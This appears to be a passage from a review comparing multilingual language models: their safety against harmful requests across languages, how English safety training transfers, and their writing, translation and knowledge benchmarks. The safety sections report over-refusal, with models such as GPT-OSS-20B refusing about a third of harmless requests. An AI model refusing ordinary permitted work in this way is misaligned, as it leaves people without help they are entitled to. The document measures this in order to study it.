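Many other studies report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This measure does the opposite and counts invalid answers in the model's favour, so Qwen3-4B would look very safe in Swahili. Neither measure is enough to judge safety in a language the model handles very poorly.

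### Safe examples and merging

Salamanca and colleagues found that their models were safest in languages that had their own examples in the fine-tuning data. They conclude that a model needs to see Swahili requests with safe answers to behave safely in Swahili. They did not publish an ablation that adds or removes only the safety examples in one language, so ordinary Swahili examples may account for part of the effect. Those examples would teach a model to give usable answers, which is mainly what Qwen3-4B lacked.

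The three regional versions of Tiny Aya provide indirect evidence. Fire, the South Asian version, had fine-tuning data in only two of MultiJail's ten languages, English and Bengali. Merging each regional version with the Global one made all three safer, especially Fire and Earth. But the merged versions were still less safe than the Global model, with worst-language scores of 77.5% for Earth, 78.1% for Fire and 82.9% for Water, compared with 87.0% for Global. A user who picks a regional version for its better translation gives up a little safety.

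The earlier study *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) compared merging a safety-tuned model and a general one with training a single model on both kinds of data. The merging method that best balanced safety and general performance reduced harm by a further 3.1% and improved general performance by 7.0%. Merging models that had each trained on one language also reduced harm and improved general performance. These results support merging, but they don't show how much Tiny Aya gained from it.

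### The judge's influence

Command A was instructed to make Tiny Aya's combined training answers safe and helpful, and it also judged whether Tiny Aya's answers on MultiJail were safe. It may therefore have favoured a style of refusal that Tiny Aya had learned from it. Salamanca and colleagues chose it as the judge because it reflects their own safety priorities. They had it judge answers directly in each language, whereas MultiJail's original procedure translates them into English first.

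In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested how much the choice of judge can affect results. They had two other models recheck 5,000 answers that their main judge had classified. On harmful requests, agreement between the main judge and Meta's Llama Guard 4, measured by kappa, was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in low-resource languages. Apertus 8B's rate of harmful answers was 4.1 percentage points higher in other languages than in English according to the main judge, but 1.6 points lower according to Llama Guard.

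A difference of two or three points between models, such as the gap between the averages of Tiny Aya and Gemma 3, is therefore too small to mean much. The gap between 94% and 54% in Swahili is much less likely to depend on the judge.

### Does English safety training carry over?

How well English safety training carries over to other languages depends partly on what it is meant to prevent. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used about 24,600 English pairs of toxic and harmless text to train models to prefer the harmless version. They had the models continue about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

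Researchers found that training a model in English to avoid toxic text also made its output less toxic in other languages. They traced this to parts of the network that respond to toxic text in many languages at once, which the English training had suppressed. The effect was weakest in languages that the model represented less like English, and the text became somewhat less fluent. All 17 languages tested have a fair amount of text available, so the result may not extend to languages with much less, such as Wolof.

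Refusal of harmful requests seemed harder to transfer between languages than reduced toxicity. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that some safety carried over from English, but concluded that developers still needed to work on other languages directly. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers trained a model on translated safety data. Training in high-resource languages made it safer, but training in low-resource languages had little or no effect. Yong and colleagues described the contrast between toxicity and refusal as an open question.

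Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other people had disabled, then used preference training to restore them. The table shows average attack success rates, in percent. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

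| Languages of the safety examples | Number of examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

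Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every group. The 70-billion-parameter results support the researchers' conclusion that English-only training is not enough. After English-only training, 19.8% of Slovenian requests still got harmful answers, against 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the 12-language run also had 12 times as many examples, which may explain part of the difference. In the smaller model, English-only training did better in the smaller languages than training in all 12.

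After English-only training, however, the smaller model answered in the user's language much less often, with a drop of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may have learned to refuse in English. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the finished models tested, nearly always refused in English, whatever the language of the request. A Slovak speaker who knows no English would be protected but wouldn't learn why the model had refused.

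The team also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, using the same number of examples for each. English examples reduced the average attack success rate across the 12 languages to 2.5%, while Latvian examples reduced it only to about 21%. Even in Latvian, the attack success rate was lower after training on English examples (6.2%) than on Latvian ones (8.1%). This agrees with *The Language Barrier* and seems to contradict the Tiny Aya team's finding.

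The models' different starting points may explain the disagreement. Llama had already learned to refuse, mostly in English, before others disabled that behaviour, so a few thousand English examples may have restored it. Tiny Aya learned to refuse from scratch and had trained on Swahili text in pretraining. Llama's Latvian may have been too weak for it to learn much from Latvian examples.

To test transfer from many languages at once, Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on safety examples in 44 languages, then applied preference training. They tested the models on 16 languages left out of training, including Basque, Hausa and Maltese. In these languages, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same as in the languages it had trained on. For Apertus 8B, the rate fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, although it was still 6.9% in Hausa.

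This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need safety examples in every language, but it doesn't show that English examples alone would have worked as well.

The one striking failure was Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, one of the training languages. Before the training, its rates were also low in Armenian and Georgian but around 30% in many European languages. Olmo may have been unable to give a usable answer in Amharic until the fine-tuning taught it to, as the Swahili results for the two Qwen models suggest.

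### Why transfer is only partial

Researchers have looked for the cause in models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a request. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested whether harmful requests could be told apart from harmless ones using these activations in 23 languages. They could be, at rates well above chance in every language, even where the models went on to answer the harmful requests. If a model already encodes that a request is harmful, it may need only a few examples to learn to act on that information, which would help explain the results in languages left out of training.

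*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that harmful requests in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the activation patterns linked to safety in English. The two findings are compatible, because a model could separate harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba while the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. The second study's evidence is only correlational.

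*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the activation pattern for refusal transfers well from languages in which a model is already safe, but not from those in which it is unsafe. This result is consistent with the difference between English and Latvian training.

### Larger models in 60 languages

The models in the MultiJail comparison are small. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested larger ones on 200 harmful English requests and on versions of them in 59 other languages, along with harmless requests worded in a similar way:

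| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, other languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Safety results in English did not reliably predict results in other languages. Olmo gave no harmful answers in English but gave them to about one request in seven in other languages, while Llama was safer outside English. Some of these differences may come from the wording, because the English tests use the original requests and the other languages use rewritten versions.

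The researchers also tested requests that referred to local groups, events and institutions. Most models gave fewer harmful answers to these, but some failures appeared only with the local references, so translated requests alone would have missed them.

Qwen3.5-27B did well on both measures in this test. On a second set, based on 500 other requests, it was just as safe but refused 17% of the harmless ones. These rates probably overstate how often harmless requests are refused, because safety experts who checked a sample judged only 65% of the supposedly harmless requests to be harmless.

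### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on attack success, so developers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Salamanca and colleagues used XSTest, which includes both unsafe questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as where to find a murder of crows. Tiny Aya Global refused 10.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 3.6% for Gemma 3 4B and 2.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. It failed to refuse 15.5% of the unsafe questions, compared with 44.0% for Gemma. Tiny Aya is therefore more cautious in general, which may explain part of its high score on MultiJail.

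XSTest is only in English, so it can't show whether Tiny Aya refuses too much in Swahili. The training experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues show why this matters. The table compares three instruction-tuned models before and after safety fine-tuning and preference training in 44 languages. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, other languages | 10.3 to 1.4 | 21.5 to 2.9 | 15.9 to 2.0 |
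| Harmless requests refused, English | 20.8 to 6.2 | 10.3 to 10.1 | 6.4 to 5.8 |
| Harmless requests refused, other languages | 10.3 to 6.3 | 2.7 to 19.8 | 4.5 to 5.3 |
| English school mathematics, correct | 63.3 to 51.4 | 83.0 to 76.2 | 84.0 to 68.5 |

Olmo's over-refusal rate hardly changed in English but rose sevenfold in other languages. A developer who checked only English would have concluded that the extra safety had not made the model less helpful. Preference training had already lowered the rate in other languages from 28.4%, its level after fine-tuning alone.

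All three models also became worse at mathematics. The researchers suggest that the general instruction data they mixed in, which made up almost three-quarters of the fine-tuning signal, may have been of lower quality than the models' original training data. If so, a developer who added the safety examples to its own post-training data might avoid much of that loss.

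## Comparisons between finished models

Most public evidence about how well models handle languages such as Yoruba or Latvian compares finished models from different developers. These comparisons can help a user choose a model, but they are observational, so they can't isolate why one model does better than another. A model with better Latvian may also be larger, have trained on more text or have learned from a stronger teacher model.

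### Tiny Aya against other small models

Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya Global, the version of Cohere's 3.35-billion-parameter model for all regions, with open-weight models of similar size. They switched off reasoning in the models that offer it. The table gives each model's average across languages, with the standard deviation in brackets. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers:

| Model | Everyday prompts, 66 languages | Technical prompts, 66 languages | Translation (ChrF), 66 languages | Global MMLU, 42 languages |
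|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 86.9 (6.2) | 67.4 (6.1) | 43.5 (14.0) | 44.9 (7.3) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.1 (18.3) | 76.7 (15.5) | 36.1 (19.4) | 54.8 (10.3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 (24.9) | 65.8 (23.2) | 38.9 (20.0) | 45.3 (6.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.3 (30.2) | 70.1 (28.5) | 30.5 (19.5) | 49.3 (11.9) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 61.6 (29.7) | 63.7 (24.4) | 32.0 (18.7) | 46.8 (10.7) |

Tiny Aya was best at everyday writing and translation, and its quality varied far less between languages. It scored about ten points below Qwen3.5-4B on technical prompts and exam questions. In African-language mathematics, Tiny Aya solved 39.2% of the problems, compared with 20.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and slightly less for Gemma 3 4B, although both of those models did better than Tiny Aya on average across all 35 languages. Native speakers had checked the translated problems, so bad translations probably don't explain the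 gap.

Tiny Aya loses its advantage in evenness on the multiple-choice test, where Gemma's scores vary slightly less across languages. One reason may be that a model that knows no Yoruba still gets about 25% by guessing, but can score close to zero when it has to write an open-ended answer in Yoruba. Multiple-choice tests therefore understate some of the weaknesses that a user would notice first.

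The choice of test languages helped Tiny Aya. The 66 languages in the writing tests all come from the list that Cohere trained it to support, while Ministral 3 supports about a dozen. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used the grammar test MultiBLiMP, whose 101 languages Cohere did not choose. These are some of the results for models before post-training, where guessing gets 50%:

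| Language | On Tiny Aya's list | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | Yes | 93.7% | 90.8% | 82.9% |
| Estonian | Yes | 91.5% | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Hindi | Yes | 67.0% | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Albanian | No | 64.6% | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| Northern Kurdish | No | 59.4% | 80.9% | 78.7% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya remains heavily skewed towards high-resource languages. Part of that skew comes from the test, which includes Gothic, Hittite and many living languages that Cohere never said the model supported. In Latvian and Estonian, Tiny Aya beats both rivals. Its poor Hindi result is harder to explain this way. Even the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scores 97.6% in Hindi, so either Tiny Aya has a serious weakness in the language or something went wrong in running the test.

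Cohere's development process may also have raised Tiny Aya's scores. The team tracked results on parts of the everyday-writing, translation and mathematics tests while choosing its data mixtures. It also chose translation systems for the test prompts in the same way as for the training prompts, so Tiny Aya had trained on similar translated text. Neither advantage is likely to account for a 20-point lead in mathematics in African languages, but they could account for a few points elsewhere.

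Another of the team's comparisons is no evidence that Tiny Aya handles local customs better than Gemma 3 4B. On NormAd, a test of social etiquette in 75 countries, at least one of four Tiny Aya versions beat Gemma in 39 countries. If all five models were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, the best of the four would beat Gemma in about 60 countries. If the models were equally good but the four versions always gave the same answers, they would beat it in about 38.

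### TildeOpen's sampling schedule

In training TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde changed both how much text they used in each of the model's 34 languages and when they used it.

The team first repeated text in every language with fewer tokens than Swedish, which had 26.1 billion. Estonian, with 15.4 billion, reached the Swedish level after 1.7 passes. Latvian, with 9.8 billion, reached 22.9 billion after 2.35 passes. They stopped at about two and a half passes because earlier research had found that models start to memorise text after three or four.

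The finished model was tested for memorisation by giving it the first half of 965 training documents and comparing its continuations with the originals. Only 51 were strongly similar, and 36 of those were translations or code, which are predictable anyway.

The training then had three phases:

| Phase | Tokens | Language mixture |
|---|---|---|
| First | 150 billion | Uniform |
| Middle | 1.35 trillion | Closer to the natural distribution |
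| Last | 500 billion | Uniform |

The uniform phases expose the model to all its languages at the beginning and end of training. The middle phase uses the larger supply of text in languages such as English and German.

"Uniform" can only be approximate, because some languages had too little text. The first and last phases together have 650 billion tokens, or about 19 billion for each of the 34 languages if code and mathematics took none. Eight languages had less than that in the whole run, even after repetition, including Irish with 0.6 billion, Icelandic with 3.9 billion and Macedonian with 8.4 billion. The schedule could change when the Irish text appeared in training, but not how much of it there was.

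### What TildeOpen does well

The comparison models were EuroLLM-22B, in a preview version, ALIA from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Google's Gemma 2, which dates from 2024. Each model saw five worked examples before each question:

| Test | TildeOpen 30B | EuroLLM 22B | ALIA 40B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 99.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 84.7% | 82.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
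| School science, translated | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| MMLU, translated | 59.9% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% |
| National exams | 66.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 71.2% |

TildeOpen leads in grammar and comprehension. In grammar, it chose the wrong sentence in 1% of cases, about a third as often as ALIA, the next best at 3.3%. Gemma 2 leads on all three knowledge tests, scoring 4.6 to 9.4 points above TildeOpen.

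The study in which professional editors marked errors in Latvian and Estonian texts supports the same conclusion as the grammar scores. The editors, all native speakers, counted both severe errors, such as invented words and bad grammar, and moderate ones, such as phrasing borrowed from English. In Latvian, TildeOpen made under one error per 100 words in a 2,652-word sample, or fewer than 27 in all, while Gemma 2 made close to 400 in 3,957 words. In Estonian, TildeOpen made slightly more than half as many errors as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2.

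The team had balanced TildeOpen's tokenizer for both languages, so the study does not show how the model writes Icelandic or Irish, for which it also had much less training text.

### Did the schedule help?

Bergmanis and colleagues credit their sampling schedule for TildeOpen's low perplexity and good grammar, but they trained no control model with the same size, text and tokenizer and without the schedule. In controlled curriculum experiments by Foroutan and colleagues, the other languages' final loss was about the same under each schedule. They did not test TildeOpen's uniform, natural, uniform sequence, but their results make a large gain from the schedule unlikely.

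Some of TildeOpen's results also suggest that its gains had causes other than giving small languages more text. Its per-character perplexity was 7.8% lower than EuroLLM's in the Baltic languages and 11.2% lower in the Romance languages, even though it trained on much less Romance text. By the TildeOpen team's breakdown of EuroLLM's data, EuroLLM had an average of about 216 billion tokens for each of its five large Western European languages. TildeOpen had 177 billion for French, 48 billion each for Italian and Portuguese, and 41 billion for Spanish. TildeOpen's larger model size, its data cleaning or a difference in sources probably contributed.

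The team controlled for post-training by fine-tuning both TildeOpen and EuroLLM on the same two million documents of translation data. TildeOpen then scored higher on COMET, 0.834 to EuroLLM's 0.825, and led for all six source languages. Its advantage in translation therefore does not come from better instruction data, but it could come from having 8 billion more parameters.

Bergmanis and colleagues argue against that explanation, noting that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they estimate to be 60 times larger, scored only 0.842. But GPT-4.1 differs from both models in nearly every way, so its score is weak evidence of what 8 billion more parameters would do for EuroLLM.

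An independent test supports the team's assessment that TildeOpen is weak in knowledge. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open-weight models the same 3,300 four-option quiz questions in English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. TildeOpen got 40% to 44% right, depending on the language, compared with 46% to 55% for EuroLLM-22B and 60% to 67% for Apertus-70B. The choice of languages puts TildeOpen at a disadvantage, since Tilde balanced the tokenizer for only one of the six, German. The results still suggest that a model can write excellent Latvian while knowing relatively little.

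### How the newest models rank

Independent evaluations from 2026 rarely test the same models on the same languages, so any ranking has to combine several of them. This table covers open-weight models only. Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Task | Languages | Models, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, % correct | 20 with little web text | Gemma 4 31B 88.2, Gemma 3 27B 86.6, Qwen3.5-35B 86.4, Llama 3.1 8B 82.9, Qwen3-30B 81.1, Tiny Aya 74.1 |
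| Translation, ChrF++ | African languages | Qwen3.5-122B 44.4, Qwen3.5-27B 41.8, Qwen3.5-4B 30.6, Apertus-8B 30.5, Qwen3-8B 20.6 |
| Factual questions, % correct | Nine Indian languages and English | Gemma 4 31B 57 to 67, Sarvam 30B 33 to 49 |
| Implied meaning, % correct | Indian languages | Gemma 4 31B 86, Sarvam 105B 77, Command A 111B 74 |

Gemma 4 31B comes first in every row that includes it. The grammar row comes from Chen and Jumelet, who scored models before post-training. That row covers languages with between 10 million and 1 billion tokens in Common Crawl, such as Welsh, Irish and Amharic. On another 36 languages with even less text, all the models scored between 62% and 69%, not far above guessing.

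The African scores come from *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026). Apertus-8B did much better than Qwen3-8B, which fits the Apertus team's decision to include far more languages. But Qwen3.5-4B matched it with half the parameters. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 scored 13 points higher than Qwen3, a larger gain than the 11 points from enlarging Qwen3.5 to 27 billion. Alibaba has not disclosed enough about either generation to show what changed. Meta's NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 600 million parameters, scored 45.7, slightly above the largest Qwen.

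Models built for Indian languages did not beat Google's general-purpose model, Gemma 4. On the factual questions in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), Gemma 4 led Sarvam 30B, one of the models built for Indian languages, by 13.5 points in English and by up to 28.3 points in Indian languages. Gemma 4 also scored higher in some Indian languages than in English. In *VakyArth* (2026), which tests whether models understand what a speaker implies, Gemma 4 beat two models more than three times its size, although Command A scored slightly higher on a harder task of judging whether one statement follows from another.

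Those tests mostly cover India's larger languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares systems for translating English into 19 Indian languages and selects Gemma 4 31B to produce training data in 12 of them. IndicTrans2, a translation model with 1 billion parameters, scored 44.0 in Bodo and 27.8 in Santali, two of the smaller languages, while Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.9 and 0.7. The gap was much smaller in Hindi, where IndicTrans2 scored 58.1 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 52.1.

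In June 2026, the best open model in Irish was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), an announcement from Údarás na Gaeltachta, the Irish agency for Irish-speaking areas. GLM 5.2 ranked ahead of several closed models.

There is little evidence on how Kimi, the Chinese company Moonshot's model family, performs in low-resource languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests models on multi-step tasks with software tools. In one group of tasks, Kimi K2.6 scored 51.7% in English, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 4 31B, but Kimi scored only about 37% in Spanish, German and French, and 33.8% in Hindi. None of these languages is low-resource, so the result suggests only that Kimi performs much worse outside English even where text is plentiful.

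Closed models remain ahead in the languages with the least text. On Sahara, a leaderboard for African languages from the University of British Columbia's NLP group, the open-weight models Command A, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B scored 29.9, 28.1 and 24.7, while the closed models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.0 and 40.6. In *DeepSEA* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 92% in mathematics in all 12 Southeast Asian languages, while Gemma 3 27B fell to 68.8% in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines.

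### What else differs between models

Model size is the easiest difference to see and one of the largest. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of size and other factors together. They wrote 100 school mathematics problems as templates in 15 languages and changed the names and numbers to make 20 versions of each, or 30,000 problems in all. They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether a given language model will solve a given problem.

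In these results, if an average model has an even chance of solving a problem, a model one standard deviation larger would have about an 85% chance. One standard deviation more web text in the language would raise the average model's chance to 68%, and one standard deviation more grammatical distance from English would lower it to 44%. A 32-billion-parameter model working in Marathi does about as well as a 10-billion-parameter model working in English. Size also helps low-resource languages more than high-resource ones, so comparing a large model with a small one exaggerates any difference in how well their developers balanced the data. But on the Irish leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash outranks the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

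The total amount of training text differs even among models of the same size. Google pretrained Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for Tiny Aya and 36 trillion for Qwen3.

Distillation makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Gemma 3 27B was one of Tiny Aya's teachers, so comparing Tiny Aya with Gemma 3 4B partly means comparing two models distilled from Google's models. Bergmanis and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing TildeOpen only with models that had not been distilled from a much larger one. This makes their comparison a better test of training methods, but it leaves out Gemma 3, which a user would want to know about.

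Post-training can change the size of a gap or reverse it. On the grammar test, Gemma 4 31B beat Tiny Aya by 8.9 points before post-training and by only 1.5 points after it. Chen and Jumelet measured the loss as a share of what a model knew above the level of guessing:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

By this measure, Gemma 3 27B lost 19% in Hebrew and 6% in English. The average loss was 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B and 1.4% for Tiny Aya. Part of these losses may be an artefact of scoring post-trained models on sentences placed inside a chat format. When asked directly which sentence was correct, Gemma 4 got 82.3% and Tiny Aya 54.8%, although the two finished models were nearly equal by the first method.

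Small changes in test settings affect results most in the smallest languages. When Gemma 4 31B translated into Bodo, Manipuri and Santali with no randomness in its word choice, it got stuck repeating itself if the prompt asked for plain text, but not if it asked for a structured format. A tester who tried only the plain-text prompt would have concluded that Gemma 4 could not translate into these languages.

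Models may also have seen the test questions in training, and outsiders can't check this when the data is closed. Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced the risk by changing the numbers in the questions, so a memorised answer is usually wrong. Mosolova and Seddah searched FineWeb-2 for the site their quiz questions came from and found only 214 mentions. This is reassuring, but a developer could still have used another source.

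The judge model can also favour one side. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Gemma 3 12B marked the answers of Sarvam and of Gemma 4, which belongs to its own model family. Favouritism probably can't explain a 28-point gap, but it might explain a smaller one. Research on LLM judges offers little help, because low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only 8 of the 33 studies surveyed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

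Leaderboards can also mislead when they average scores over different sets of tests. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* has six tests and averages each model's scores over only the tests it took. A model that scored 80 on an easy test and 40 on a hard one would average 60, and would rank below a model that took only the easy test and scored 70. The institute publishes the number of tests each model took, so readers can exclude partial results.

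A model can also have a small gap between languages just because it scores poorly in all of them. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests whether models can turn a question into a database query, Sarvam 105B scored 7.0 points lower on average in five Indian languages than in English, while Gemma 3 27B scored 18.6 points lower. But Sarvam got only 20% right in English and 13% in the Indian languages.

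### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether TildeOpen's schedule helped, its developers would have to train a second model with the same number of parameters, the same tokenizer and the same text, repeated the same number of times, but with the languages mixed evenly throughout. The original run took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, so repeating it at full size is hardly realistic. Training two smaller models, one with each schedule, would take far less compute, and several runs of each would show how much the scores vary by chance.

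A useful test for Tiny Aya would be to post-train the base version of Gemma 3 4B on Tiny Aya's fine-tuning data, as Tilde did with EuroLLM. If Gemma then matched Tiny Aya on mathematics in African languages, the post-training data would explain most of Tiny Aya's lead. If Gemma still trailed, Tiny Aya's pretraining or tokenizer would be the likelier cause. The test would need languages that neither developer had chosen and problems that neither had seen, and native speakers would have to judge the writing.

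When nobody can retrain the models, statistics can still separate some of the factors that differ between them. Enevoldsen and colleagues included several sizes from each model family, so that the architecture, tokenizer and data mixture stay roughly the same while size changes. Their method accounts for 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how well particular models do in particular languages after adjusting for each model's general strength and each language's difficulty. Developers' choices about data, tokenizers and post-training presumably explain much of the remainder, but the method cannot separate their effects.

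A small test may be enough for someone who only needs to choose a model. The method predicts a model's score in an untested language to within about 6 percentage points using only the model's size, its reasoning mode and the language's features. Adding results from 10 problem templates in that language reduces the error to about 4 points.
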